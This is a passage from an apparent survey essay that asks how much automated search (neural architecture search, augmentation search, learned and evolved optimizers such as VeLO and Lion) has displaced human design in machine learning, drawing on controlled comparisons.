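Goldblum and colleagues report that choosing among many models by their accuracy on held-out data causes little overfitting. The amount of overfitting depends on the noise in the measured accuracy. For a classifier with 90% accuracy on 10,000 held-out pictures, the standard deviation from sampling is only 0.3 percentage points.

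### Who designs the outer loop?

In all these methods, people choose the objective, the search space and the tasks. A second outer loop could learn some of these, but each added loop needs its own objective and search space.

Jürgen Schmidhuber built this regress into his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn* (Schmidhuber, 1987). The thesis applies genetic programming, which evolves program code, to itself. One level evolves programs, the next evolves the methods for changing programs, and further levels can follow. In the abstract, which Langdon reproduces in a bibliography of genetic programming, Schmidhuber argues that a small number of algorithms can't capture the essence of learning. In later slides, Schmidhuber (2017) describes a framework around self-modifying code that lets only "useful"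 changes survive, though someone still has to define what counts as useful.

In his later systems, Schmidhuber tried to combine the levels into one. His paper *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* describes a network that can observe and change its own weights, including those that control how it makes the changes. He still derived its initial learning algorithm by hand. His *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn* (2020) traces this work through to the Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Its designer has to supply the goal and the axioms.

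So some part of the system always comes from people, but the regress argument doesn't establish how large that part has to be. Baxter considers the objection that learning a bias (the assumptions that let a learner generalize) only replaces one hard choice with another, and replies that the second choice is often much easier. A designer who can't name the right features may still be able to name a kind of network that could compute them. Clune's example of Darwinian evolution suggests that the fixed part can be very simple.

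A wider search space leaves less for people to design, but it generally takes more tasks and more training runs to search reliably, and people still have to choose the tasks. Ortega and colleagues ask what property a class of tasks must have for agents to learn a given ability from it, and they knew of no adequate formal language for answering that question. People may therefore contribute much less to the update rule while still contributing a lot through their choice of tasks.

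### Outside the meta-training tasks

Suppose the coins used in meta-training all had biases between 0.4 and 0.6. After three heads in three tosses, the optimal learner for these coins gives another head a probability of 0.52, which is a much better prediction for them than the general rule's 0.8. But for a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, the general rule's prediction gradually approaches 0.95, while the specialized learner's never goes above 0.6, however many tosses there are. A real network might do better or worse than the specialized learner here, because meta-training never tested it on such a biased coin.

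For a finite list of possible tasks, the Bayes-optimal learner's total loss is at most log₂(1/P) bits more than that of a predictor that knew the task from the start, where P is the probability of that task in meta-training. If the probability is one in 1,000, the extra loss is at most about 10 bits, however long the task lasts. The extra loss has no limit for a task with probability zero.

Baxter's guarantee is limited in the same way, because it covers only new tasks from the environment that supplied the training tasks. If the features allow an average error of 5% across that environment, at most one in ten new tasks can have an error of 50% or more. Theory therefore supports expecting good results near the meta-training distribution, if the outer loop has enough tasks and optimizes well, but it guarantees nothing far from that distribution. A rule learned on small grid worlds may still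 work on Atari games if the two share enough structure, but we can't use any of these theorems to calculate how much is enough.

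## Controlled comparisons: architectures and data augmentation

Once networks learned their own features, much of the human work moved to designing architectures. Neural architecture search tries to automate that work too. It is a good test of the trend because researchers eventually compared it with very simple alternatives, and the results led many of them to reinterpret its early successes.

### A network that designs networks

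In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one network, the controller, to design others. The controller outputs a sequence of choices that set, for each layer, the height, width and number of filters (a convolutional network's small detectors) and which earlier layers to connect to. A program then builds the proposed network and trains it for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, on 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy on another 5,000 pictures determines the controller's reward.

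The controller learns by a policy gradient method. After a batch of m candidates, it moves its parameters θ in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ) (Rₖ − b)

where aₜ is the t-th choice in candidate k, Rₖ is that candidate's reward, and b is a moving average of past rewards. The controller gets one number for each network trained, so it needs a lot of them. It tried 12,800 architectures on CIFAR-10, with 800 networks training at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), puts the duration at two weeks, which comes to 11,200 GPU-days.

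The search's best design had a test error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65%. Two versions of DenseNet, the leading hand-designed network, had errors of 3.74% and 3.46%. Starting from a plain list of layer types, the search therefore came close to the best human designs, and a human adjustment closed most of the remaining gap. People also chose where to put the pooling layers, which shrink the picture.

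The method did better on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, where the controller designed a recurrent cell, the formula that a network applies at each word. The resulting model had a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the previous best. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Zoph and Le also ran a random search on this task, and the controller's best cells did better than the random ones.

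### Cheaper searches

*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that avoids most of the computation wasted in training each candidate network from scratch just to measure its accuracy. ENAS treats every candidate as part of one large network, and candidates that use the same operation share that operation's weights. It first trains the shared weights for one pass through the data, sampling candidates as it goes. It then fixes the weights and trains the controller to choose candidates that do well with them on held-out data. These two phases alternate until the search ends, when ENAS samples several candidates and retrains the best one from scratch.

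The search took under 16 hours on one GPU and found a network with 2.89% error on CIFAR-10. But the scores are less reliable than those from full training. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that weight sharing prevents any single architecture from reaching its best performance. A good design may therefore look mediocre during the search.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller as well. Where a designer would choose one operation for a connection, DARTS applies all the candidate operations and takes a weighted average of their outputs:

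ō(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] o(x)

Here x is the input, o is one of the operations and αₒ is its adjustable score. With three operations and scores of 1, 0 and 0, the operations' weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. These weights change smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can adjust the architecture. The inner loop changes the network's weights to reduce the training loss, and the outer loop changes the scores to reduce the loss on held-out data. Completing the inner loop after each change to the scores would take too much computation, so DARTS estimates its result from a single training step. After the search, DARTS keeps only the strongest operations and trains the resulting network from scratch.

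Liu and colleagues ran this search four times, which took four GPU-days in total, and picked the architecture that did best on held-out data. Its test error was 2.76%. AmoebaNet, a network found by evolution, had reached 2.55% after 3,150 GPU-days.

### How good are random architectures?

These papers compared their methods with very weak versions of random search. Pham and colleagues tried one random architecture, while Liu and colleagues tried 8 random architectures for text and 24 for images. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search about as much computation as DARTS, in the same search spaces.

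They tested two versions of random search. One started training hundreds of random architectures, kept the best quarter after a short time, trained those four times as long, and repeated the process. The other used weight sharing, as ENAS does, but drew candidates at random, without a controller. All three methods below used 9 to 10 GPU-days on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 to 2 GPU-days on Penn Treebank.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
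|---|---|---|
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |

DARTS kept a small lead on images. Random search with weight sharing came first on text, but a second run with new random seeds gave a perplexity of 56.5, so that win isn't reliable either. A hand-designed text model had already reached 54.4, though it used an output technique that might have improved the searched cells too. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent conference papers on architecture search and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

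Random search still keeps the best of many candidates, so this comparison doesn't establish how good a typical architecture is. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends a second baseline, random sampling, which measures the average performance of architectures in a search space. If that average is already high, the people who designed the space deserve much of the credit for the results.

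Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, made this comparison for eight search methods on five picture datasets. They drew eight random architectures from each method's own search space, used the method to find eight more, and trained both groups with the same recipe. They measured the relative improvement in accuracy,

100 × (searched − random) / random.

The improvement averaged about 0.14% over the 40 combinations of method and dataset, and was negative in 13 of them. Only one method, PDARTS, beat the random average on all five datasets. Most of the methods had settings tuned on CIFAR-10, and the results varied more on the other datasets.

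The training recipe made a much bigger difference than architecture search. Yang and colleagues trained random architectures from the DARTS space with a plain recipe and with one that included longer training, wider networks and stronger augmentation. The stronger recipe raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than three percentage points, while the largest gain from any search on that dataset was 0.69 points. Not all of the recipe's gain can be credited to human design, because it included AutoAugment, which was itself found by search.

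Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space. Their accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Liu and colleagues' published result for DARTS corresponds to 97.24%, less than one standard deviation above the random average. Replacing the available operations with deliberately inefficient ones lowered the average by only 0.18 points. When Yang and colleagues retrained 32 architectures with a different seed, the correlation between the two rankings implied that about a quarter of all pairs changed order. It would be hard for a search to find the best network among candidates this similar.

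The designers had built so much knowledge into the layout of the cells that there was little left for the search to find. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) concludes more harshly that architecture search "by and large does not work", but tests on a few well-studied image datasets don't support so broad a claim. *NAS-FAS* (2020) reports that a variant of DARTS beat random sampling in all four search spaces tested for face anti-spoofing, which means telling a live face from a photograph or a mask. It also found that the choice of search space had a large effect.

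### Searched designs that lasted

The best-known success is EfficientNet, which Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le published in 2019. They searched for a small network that balanced accuracy against computation, then increased its depth, width and input image size together in fixed proportions. The largest version reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet and matched the best network of the time with about an eighth of its parameters. Many researchers used EfficientNet for years afterwards, which is better evidence of its value than a narrow win on CIFAR-10.

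Even for EfficientNet, search explains only part of the gain, because people devised the scaling rule, which also improved hand-designed networks. In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Irwan Bello and colleagues gave the older ResNet design a modern training recipe and a new scaling rule. Their networks were about as accurate as EfficientNets and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on Google's chips. The searched design improved on what people were using in 2019, but its advantage shrank once human designs were trained and scaled with the same care.

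Primer is a stronger case for search. David So and colleagues (2021) found it by evolving transformer programs from low-level operations, which gave the search much more freedom than choosing among ready-made layers. The two most important changes were squaring the output of the activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and adding a small convolution to the attention layers. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer needed about a third of an ordinary transformer's training computation to reach the same performance when given one worked example per task. The search had used far smaller models, so the gain held over a large increase in scale. The two changes are easy to copy by hand, and some released language models use the squared activation.

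### Augmentation: from a large search to none

Data augmentation is easier to compare fairly, because researchers can keep the network and most of the training recipe fixed and change only how the images are altered.

A policy in *AutoAugment* consists of five sub-policies, and the training program picks one at random for each image. Each sub-policy applies two operations in order, each with its own probability and strength. With 16 operations, 11 probabilities and 10 strengths, there are (16 × 11 × 10)², or about 3.1 million, possible sub-policies. The controller tried about 15,000 complete policies per dataset. To save time on CIFAR-10, the search scored policies with a small network trained on only 4,000 images, but it still took 5,000 GPU-hours. The ImageNet search took 15,000 GPU-hours.

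The learned policies reduced error on CIFAR-10 to 1.5%, from a previous best of 2.1%. The search also chose sensible operations for each dataset. It often inverted the colours in photographs of house numbers, which leaves the digits readable, but almost never did so for the objects in CIFAR-10. The policy learned on ImageNet also reduced errors in recognizing types of cars and aircraft.

A year later, several of the same researchers replaced most of this with two numbers, N and M, in *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019). For each picture, the method picks N operations from a list of 14, all with equal probability, and applies them at the same strength M. The researchers could choose N and M by grid search on the actual task, and on CIFAR-10 they tried only five settings. *TrivialAugment* (2021) removed even this search by applying one random operation to each picture at a random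 strength.

The table gives test accuracies for a Wide-ResNet on the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten.

| Augmentation | Settings to search | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 96.1% | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| AutoAugment | About 10³² policies | 97.4% | 82.9% | 77.6% |
| RandAugment | Two numbers | 97.3% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
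| TrivialAugment | None | 97.5% | 84.3% | 78.1% |

The TrivialAugment results come from separate training runs and use a wider range of augmentation strengths, so differences of a few tenths of a point don't mean much. Still, a method with nothing to tune did at least as well as a search that used thousands of GPU-hours.

Scale is one reason the large search lost its advantage. AutoAugment relied on the assumption that a policy that suits a small network and a small dataset will also suit large ones. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) calls this a major premise of searching on a substitute task. Cubuk and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and found that the best augmentation strength rose with the size of the network and the number of training images, whereas AutoAugment's strengths were fixed by its small-scale search.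 On the largest EfficientNet, AutoAugment raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.0% to 84.4%, while RandAugment, with its strength M chosen for that network, raised it to 85.0%.

AutoAugment still did slightly better in a few cases, including a small Wide-ResNet on both CIFAR datasets and an object detection task. The searches also helped people find the simpler rule. Cubuk and colleagues kept most of AutoAugment's operations and took the idea of a shared strength from *Population Based Augmentation* (2019). That search used less compute and learned how the policy should change during training, and the strengths of different operations changed in similar ways. People worked out which part of the search results mattered, then replaced the search with a short hand-written rule. Anyone extrapolating from hand-designed parts to learned ones has to allow for this kind of reversal.

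### Learning which data to use

The learned method looks more promising for the related problem of choosing training data. *DataRater* (2025), by Dan Calian and colleagues at Google DeepMind, trains a network to score texts. In the inner loop, a language model learns from texts weighted by these scores. The outer loop uses a meta-gradient to adjust the scoring network to reduce the language model's loss on held-out text. Later training runs can drop the lowest-scoring texts.

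Calian and colleagues learned the scores with models of 400 million parameters and tested the filtered data on models of up to one billion. On the Pile, a large and loosely filtered collection of text, the filter reduced the computation that the largest model needed to reach the same performance by nearly half. It helped much less on C4, which people had already cleaned. The gain persisted in larger models, but the largest was only 2.5 times the size of those used to learn the scores. Training the scoring network also takes computation, so this method makes most sense for data that many models will use.

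### Language models as architects

Conventional architecture search can only combine operations that people have listed. In *EvoSkillRec*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this limit in recommendation systems by having a language model write new modules as code. Successful modules join a library that later rounds of the search can use. The library still starts with pieces of published human designs because, as Li and colleagues observe, unconstrained code edits often produce invalid or ineffective architectures.

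In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), Yixiu Liu and colleagues described ASI-Arch, a system in which language models proposed new forms of linear attention, wrote the code and analysed the results. Linear attention needs less compute than the attention in ordinary transformers. After 1,773 experiments and about 20,000 GPU-hours, Liu and colleagues reported 106 designs that they called state of the art.

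The comparison with AlphaGo is hard to justify. The search used models of about 20 million parameters and the final tests used models of about 340 million, so the results are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. The gains over hand-designed linear attention were small, and choosing the best of so many noisy results exaggerates them. The paper also presents a "scaling law" for discovery: the total number of successful designs grows steadily with computation. Any search with a constant success rate would produce the same steady growth, even if its later designs were no better than its early ones.

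*Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) tests much more directly whether small-scale gains hold at larger scale. Its method, Population Evolution, runs five searches in parallel on related small tasks. A language model, GPT-5.5 in the main experiments, edits the model or training code, and each search receives results showing how its ideas worked in the other four. A candidate must improve results on at least two of those four tasks before the program retrains it at a larger scale. For language models and vision-language models (which take both text and pictures), it must also pass two tests on about a tenth of the data before a full training run.

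| Task | Successful / tested at the final scale | Best gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking recommendations | 18 / 60 | 6.19% |
| Predicting video watch time | 5 / 7 | 2.17% |
| Reinforcement learning for code | 2 / 12 | 6.64% |
| Language model training | 13 / 39 | 2.48% |
| Vision-language model training | 57 / 61 | 8.78% |

The criteria for success differ between tasks, so the rates are only roughly comparable. But in three of the five tasks, most candidates failed at the final scale, although all had passed smaller tests. One ranking design improved results by 10.66% on another small dataset but made them 0.79% worse on the large one.

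Searching at small scale was still the better use of computation. Peng and colleagues gave the same total computation to five searches that fully trained every candidate. On the language model, each of these searches completed only 14 rounds, compared with 100 in the small-scale searches, and none of their 70 candidates reached the required gain of 1%. With vision-language models, 12 of 100 candidates did.

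The percentages are relative, so they make the language-model result look larger than it is. The best candidate raised average accuracy on seven tests by about one percentage point, to 41.25%. The "full-scale" language model had only 185 million parameters, so we can't tell whether the gain would last in a model of the size that companies release. The successful changes were useful refinements of techniques that people had already invented. They adjusted an optimizer and the way the model represents word positions, or averaged the model's weights from late in training.

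The reinforcement learning result was the least robust. The searches started from GRPO and could rewrite its loss and its rule for filtering practice answers. The best gain in the small-scale runs was 32.35%, but this meant solving 15 of 408 problems instead of about 11. With a model twice as large, the best gain was 6.64%. The best discovered version solved 23.10% of 632 programming tasks not used in the selection, while unmodified GRPO solved 23.26%.

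## Controlled comparisons: learned and discovered optimizers

Almost every neural network needs an optimizer, and the same optimizer can train networks with very different architectures. If an outer loop found a better optimizer, the gains over many later training runs could justify the computation used in the search. But the optimizer would have to work on new tasks, especially the very large ones that use most of the computation.

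### A network in place of a formula

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the optimizer's formula with a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step the network receives the gradient of one parameter and outputs the change to that parameter. The same network handles every parameter but keeps a separate memory for each, so it needs only two layers of 20 units. The update is

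θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + Δₜ, where (Δₜ, hₜ₊₁) = m(∇ₜ, hₜ; φ)

Here ∇ₜ is the gradient, hₜ is the memory, and φ stands for the weights of the optimizer network m. The outer loop adjusts φ to reduce the sum of the model's losses over the whole run. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained the learned optimizer with Adam, which is hand-designed.

The learned optimizer was meta-trained on a digit-recognition network with one layer of 20 hidden units, in runs of 100 steps. It learned faster than Adam and other standard optimizers, even though each of those had a tuned learning rate. It stayed ahead on networks with twice as many hidden units or a second layer, and in runs of 200 steps. But it stopped working well when the activation function was changed from a smooth curve to ReLU, the kind of change that Adam's users make without worrying about the optimizer.

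### VeLO

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to solve the transfer problem with far more computation and far more varied tasks. VeLO uses a tiny network, with four units in each hidden layer, to calculate the change to each parameter from its gradient and several running averages. This network has to be tiny because it runs once per parameter at every step. A larger recurrent network runs only once for each block of weights and sets the tiny network's weights for that block. It receives the training loss and the fraction of the run completed, so it can set its own learning-rate schedule.

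Metz and colleagues trained VeLO with evolution strategies, scoring each perturbed copy of the optimizer by the final training loss of models it had trained from start to finish. Full runs avoid the bias of short windows, but they made the search extremely compute-intensive. It used 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months in total.

A program generated the meta-training tasks by combining model types, datasets, loss functions and sizes at random. The tasks included image classifiers, language models, autoencoders and other learned optimizers. The program also altered some tasks, for example by lowering numerical precision or delaying gradients.

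The main test used 83 tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. VeLO without any tuning beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task. On about half, Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. On more than 85%, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a close relative of Adam. However, Metz and colleagues acknowledge that the 83 tasks resemble the ones used in meta-training.

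They also found that VeLO fell behind tuned baselines on models above about 500 million parameters. Only a few of its meta-training tasks had used models even 5% of that size. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer that used a quarter as much data per step. Its performance also got worse as runs approached 200,000 steps, the longest in its meta-training. It did badly on a simulated walking robot too, though unlike OPEN it had never trained on reinforcement learning.

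At four times Adam's speed, VeLO saves 45 minutes on a task that takes Adam an hour. Recovering the 4,000 TPU-months used to train VeLO would then take roughly 3.9 million such tasks, ignoring the extra time that each VeLO step takes. If each task would otherwise need 15 runs to tune Adam's learning rate, about 200,000 tasks would be enough. A modest saving on a handful of the largest training runs could recover that compute much sooner, but VeLO doesn't work on those runs.

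### Racing to a target

Optimizers are hard to compare by their training curves, because one may be ahead early and behind later. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long each optimizer takes to reach a fixed level of performance. It covers several realistic workloads (combinations of a model and a dataset) and uses the same hardware for every optimizer. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, runs the benchmark.

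*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) retested VeLO on four AlgoPerf workloads. VeLO's developers had reported that it matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six workloads from an early version of the same benchmark. The retest added more hand-designed optimizers, all at default settings. In the table, a score of 1 means an optimizer was the fastest on every workload, and 0 means it reached no target in time or was always far behind.

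| Optimizer | Speed to training target | Speed to validation target |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told to expect a run 25% shorter | 0.16 | 0.74 |

VeLO's outer loop was designed to minimize training loss, but plain Adam did far better on that measure. VeLO did best on validation data, the held-out examples that matter more to most users. Rezk and colleagues suspect that this was partly accidental, because VeLO fitted the training data less closely and completed fewer steps in the available time, both of which can reduce overfitting. The cause may not matter to someone who only wants an accurate model, but the baselines were untuned. On ImageNet, a run with tuned hyperparameters reached 77.5% validation accuracy, compared with 72.9% for VeLO.

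Rezk and colleagues also dispute that VeLO needs no hyperparameters, since the user has to specify how many steps the run will last. VeLO reached the training target for predicting ad clicks only when given a shorter run length, and the target for classifying molecules only when given the full length. The criticism seems a little harsh, because most hand-designed learning-rate schedules need the same number, but VeLO's main attraction was that nobody would have to tune it.

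AlgoPerf later held an open competition with two contests. In the first, entries came with a range of hyperparameters for the organizers to try; in the second, they had to tune themselves during training. Distributed Shampoo won the first and Schedule-Free AdamW the second, and both are hand-designed. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports training speed gains of 28% and 8% over their respective baselines. Five different entries were fastest on at least one of the eight main workloads, so neither winner was the best choice for all of them. The competition gives little evidence about methods that nobody entered, but these margins suggest how large an improvement remains when the baseline is strong. They are much smaller than the fourfold speed-ups on VeLO's own test tasks.

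### Evolving programs

A network like VeLO is hard to interpret, and it adds computation to every training step. Another approach is to search for a short program, which people can read, simplify and copy into their own code.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to entire learning algorithms. Each candidate was a program with three initially empty functions: one to set up its memory, one to make a prediction, and one to change the memory after seeing the correct answer. Evolution inserted, removed and altered instructions, using 65 mathematical operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, with no neural networks or gradients among them.

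Good programs in this space are extremely rare. Even for fitting a straight line, with only the necessary operations allowed, about one random program in 10 million did as well as a standard method. Random search is therefore ineffective here, although it had nearly matched the best methods in architecture search.

In one experiment, small two-layer networks generated the data, and the search could use only the operations needed to build such a network. With one task, evolution produced a program with the right weights hard-coded. With 100 tasks, no fixed weights would work for all of them, and evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients by working backwards through the layers. So an outer loop given too few tasks can find solutions to those tasks instead of a learning algorithm.

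A broader search evolved programs to tell apart pairs of object classes from CIFAR-10. The best evolved program was 84.06% accurate, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The comparison was unusually fair, because Real and colleagues used as much computation to tune the hand-designed network as they had to discover and tune the evolved program. But two-layer networks were decades out of date for image recognition, and the search space couldn't express convolution.

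Several of the same researchers then narrowed the search to the optimizer. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues started an evolutionary search from AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. The search took about 3,000 TPU-days, roughly a fortieth of VeLO's chip time. Programs that kept improving on the small search tasks often became worse on larger ones, so the researchers tested promising candidates on tasks 10 and then 100 times as large.

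The winning program needed a lot of manual cleanup. It divided a number by the square root of its square, which is equivalent to taking its sign. Chen and colleagues removed an arcsine and a clipping step that made no difference to the results, and merged two averaging steps into one. They called the result Lion. The table compares it with AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) gives AdamW's equations in an equivalent form.

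| Part of the update | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g | m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g, after the parameter update |
| Average squared gradient | v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g² | None |
| Direction | u = m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) | u = sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g) |
| New parameter | θ − α(u + λθ) | θ − α(u + λθ) |

The gradient is g, the learning rate is α, and the term λθ is weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero. In AdamW, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages m and v. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and the small number ε prevents division by zero. In Lion, β₁ sets how much the latest gradient counts in the current step, and β₂ sets how quickly old gradients fade from the average.

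Suppose a parameter's gradient alternates between 3 and −1. Its average is 1 and its average square is 5, so AdamW moves the parameter by about 1/√5 = 0.45 times the learning rate. Lion moves it by the full learning rate, because it keeps only the sign of the average. AdamW therefore takes smaller steps relative to its learning rate when gradients disagree, and Lion is run with a smaller learning rate to compensate. Lion also stores one running average per parameter instead of two. Each average takes about 4 GB for every billion parameters at ordinary 32-bit precision, according to Ranganath.

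Lion's advantage depended a lot on the task. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of one vision transformer from 75.48% to 77.44%, but only from 80.12% to 80.77% with strong data augmentation. On a standard convolutional network, it was 0.11 percentage points better than AdamW. With language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters trained on a very large dataset, Chen and colleagues saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and a hand-designed optimizer, though models trained with Lion scored slightly higher on language tasks. Google deployed Lion in the system that predicts clicks on its search advertisements, which is more adoption than most discovered algorithms get.

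A later search, in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also arrived at sign-based updates, which the paper presents as independent support for Lion's design. However, its training runs lasted only 500 steps. The evolved β₂ of 0.936 averages over roughly the last 16 gradients, compared with about 1,000 for Adam's usual 0.999, and such a short memory may not suit a long run.

### Equal tuning

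As with PPO and GRPO, a performance gap between two optimizers may come mostly from unequal tuning. Ranganath warns that reported gains may also shrink as models grow.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tuned AdamW and other optimizers with equal care on language models of several sizes. The best alternatives were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models below one billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The fastest optimizers treated each block of weights as a matrix instead of adjusting every weight separately. Lion, which adjusts every weight separately, performed about as well as AdamW.

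*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared 11 methods on models of up to 720 million parameters, varying the model, the batch size (the amount of data per step) and the length of training. Varying the batch size is particularly important for Lion, because its developers found that its lead over AdamW grew with the batch size. A comparison at only one batch size could make Lion look much better or worse than it generally is.

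If the advantage keeps shrinking at the same pace, the choice of optimizer may matter little for the largest models. But that prediction extrapolates from models of about a billion parameters to ones hundreds of times larger, and companies that train such models have not all gone back to AdamW.

### Muon

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues designed by hand and published in 2024, spread faster than any other optimizer in this period. For each weight matrix, it keeps a running average of the gradients. If the singular value decomposition of this average is UΣVᵀ, Muon replaces the average with approximately UVᵀ, so that a few directions don't dominate the update. It computes this replacement with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

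Within about a year, companies were training large language models with Muon, and researchers had made it a standard baseline. *OmniOpt* (2026), a benchmark, uses it to represent all matrix-based optimizers. Muon was also among the fast methods in the equal-tuning comparison, so its advantage over AdamW shrank there too as models grew.

Muon gives every direction of an update matrix the same size, much as Lion does for every entry. The outer loop that found Lion was unlikely to find a method that works on directions, because its search space, as Chen and colleagues note, was biased towards existing simple optimizers and lacked the functions needed for more advanced methods such as Shampoo. Muon's designers weren't confined to those functions. They used automatic search only to choose the coefficients of Muon's multiplication rounds, after they had worked out what those rounds should do.

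### Learned optimizers on a small budget

Research on learned optimizers since VeLO has used far less compute. Several groups have concluded that the optimizer's form and the choice of training runs matter more than total compute.

Learned optimizers have a known weakness on networks wider than those they were meta-trained on. Doubling a layer's width doubles the number of inputs that each unit in the next layer adds up, so if every weight changes by the same amount and in a consistent direction, the output moves about twice as far. An optimizer meta-trained on narrow networks will therefore take steps that are too large on wide ones. In *μLO* (2024), Benjamin Thérien and colleagues corrected learned optimizers for width using a scaling rule that people had derived mathematically. With the same amount of meta-training computation, the corrected optimizers transferred much better to wider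 networks than uncorrected ones, and also did better on deeper networks and longer training runs.

Other work has reduced the computation needed to learn from long runs. *GradMetaNet* (2025) uses persistent evolution strategies, which divide training runs of up to 5,000 steps into 50-step pieces. The method keeps a running total of earlier perturbations, so the outer loop can still credit a change whose benefits come later. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, spend more of the meta-training on the later stages of runs, where learned optimizers tend to fail, and add guidance from an expert. Their method takes less than seven hours on one GPU and greatly improved existing learned optimizers on long runs, including the training of language models and ImageNet classifiers. Huang and colleagues, writing almost four years after VeLO,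 describe earlier learned optimizers as "often unable to compete with hand-designed optimizers".

*Celo2* (2026) describes a learned optimizer that was meta-trained for 4.5 GPU-hours and normalizes the size of each update. According to the paper, the optimizer remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than those in its meta-training, and beat both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW.

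VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months equal about 2.9 million chip-hours, roughly 650,000 times as much as *Celo2* used. The chips differ, but by far too little to explain that gap. If the result holds up, VeLO was not limited by a lack of computation. The improvement came mostly from people finding a better form for the optimizer and a better way to meta-train it. That is encouraging for learned optimizers, but it fits poorly with the view that search replaces human design as computation grows.

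AdamW is also no longer the strongest baseline. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best hand-designed optimizers were about 10% faster than AdamW under equal tuning, so a learned optimizer could beat AdamW but not Muon. A fair test would give Muon and the learned optimizer the same tuning budget on models of several billion parameters, and count the time each step takes. Someone other than the developers would also need to run it, since VeLO performed considerably better in its developers' tests than in the retest.

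For now, large outer-loop searches have not displaced hand-designed optimizers, despite research that began well before 2016 and included one of the largest meta-training runs ever attempted. The failures at large scale don't rule out a learned optimizer that works there, because nobody has meta-trained one mainly on models of that size. Doing so would take a great deal of compute, since evolution strategies need many complete training runs and a single large one can already take months. A learned optimizer for the largest models therefore has to be meta-trained on much smaller ones and then transfer, and so far hand-derived rules have helped transfer the most.

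## Controlled comparisons: hyperparameters in reinforcement learning

A program can choose the hyperparameters of a hand-designed algorithm, which is less ambitious than learning a whole optimizer. Reinforcement learning has a lot to gain from this, because its algorithms have many hyperparameters and a small change to one can determine whether an agent learns anything.

### How much the settings matter

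As hand-designed reinforcement learning algorithms have improved, they have also gained more hyperparameters to tune. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) counts the hyperparameters of well-known algorithms, excluding those that define the network. Q-learning, from 1989, has three. DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the screen in 2013, has 16. Its descendant Rainbow has 25, and PPO has 24.

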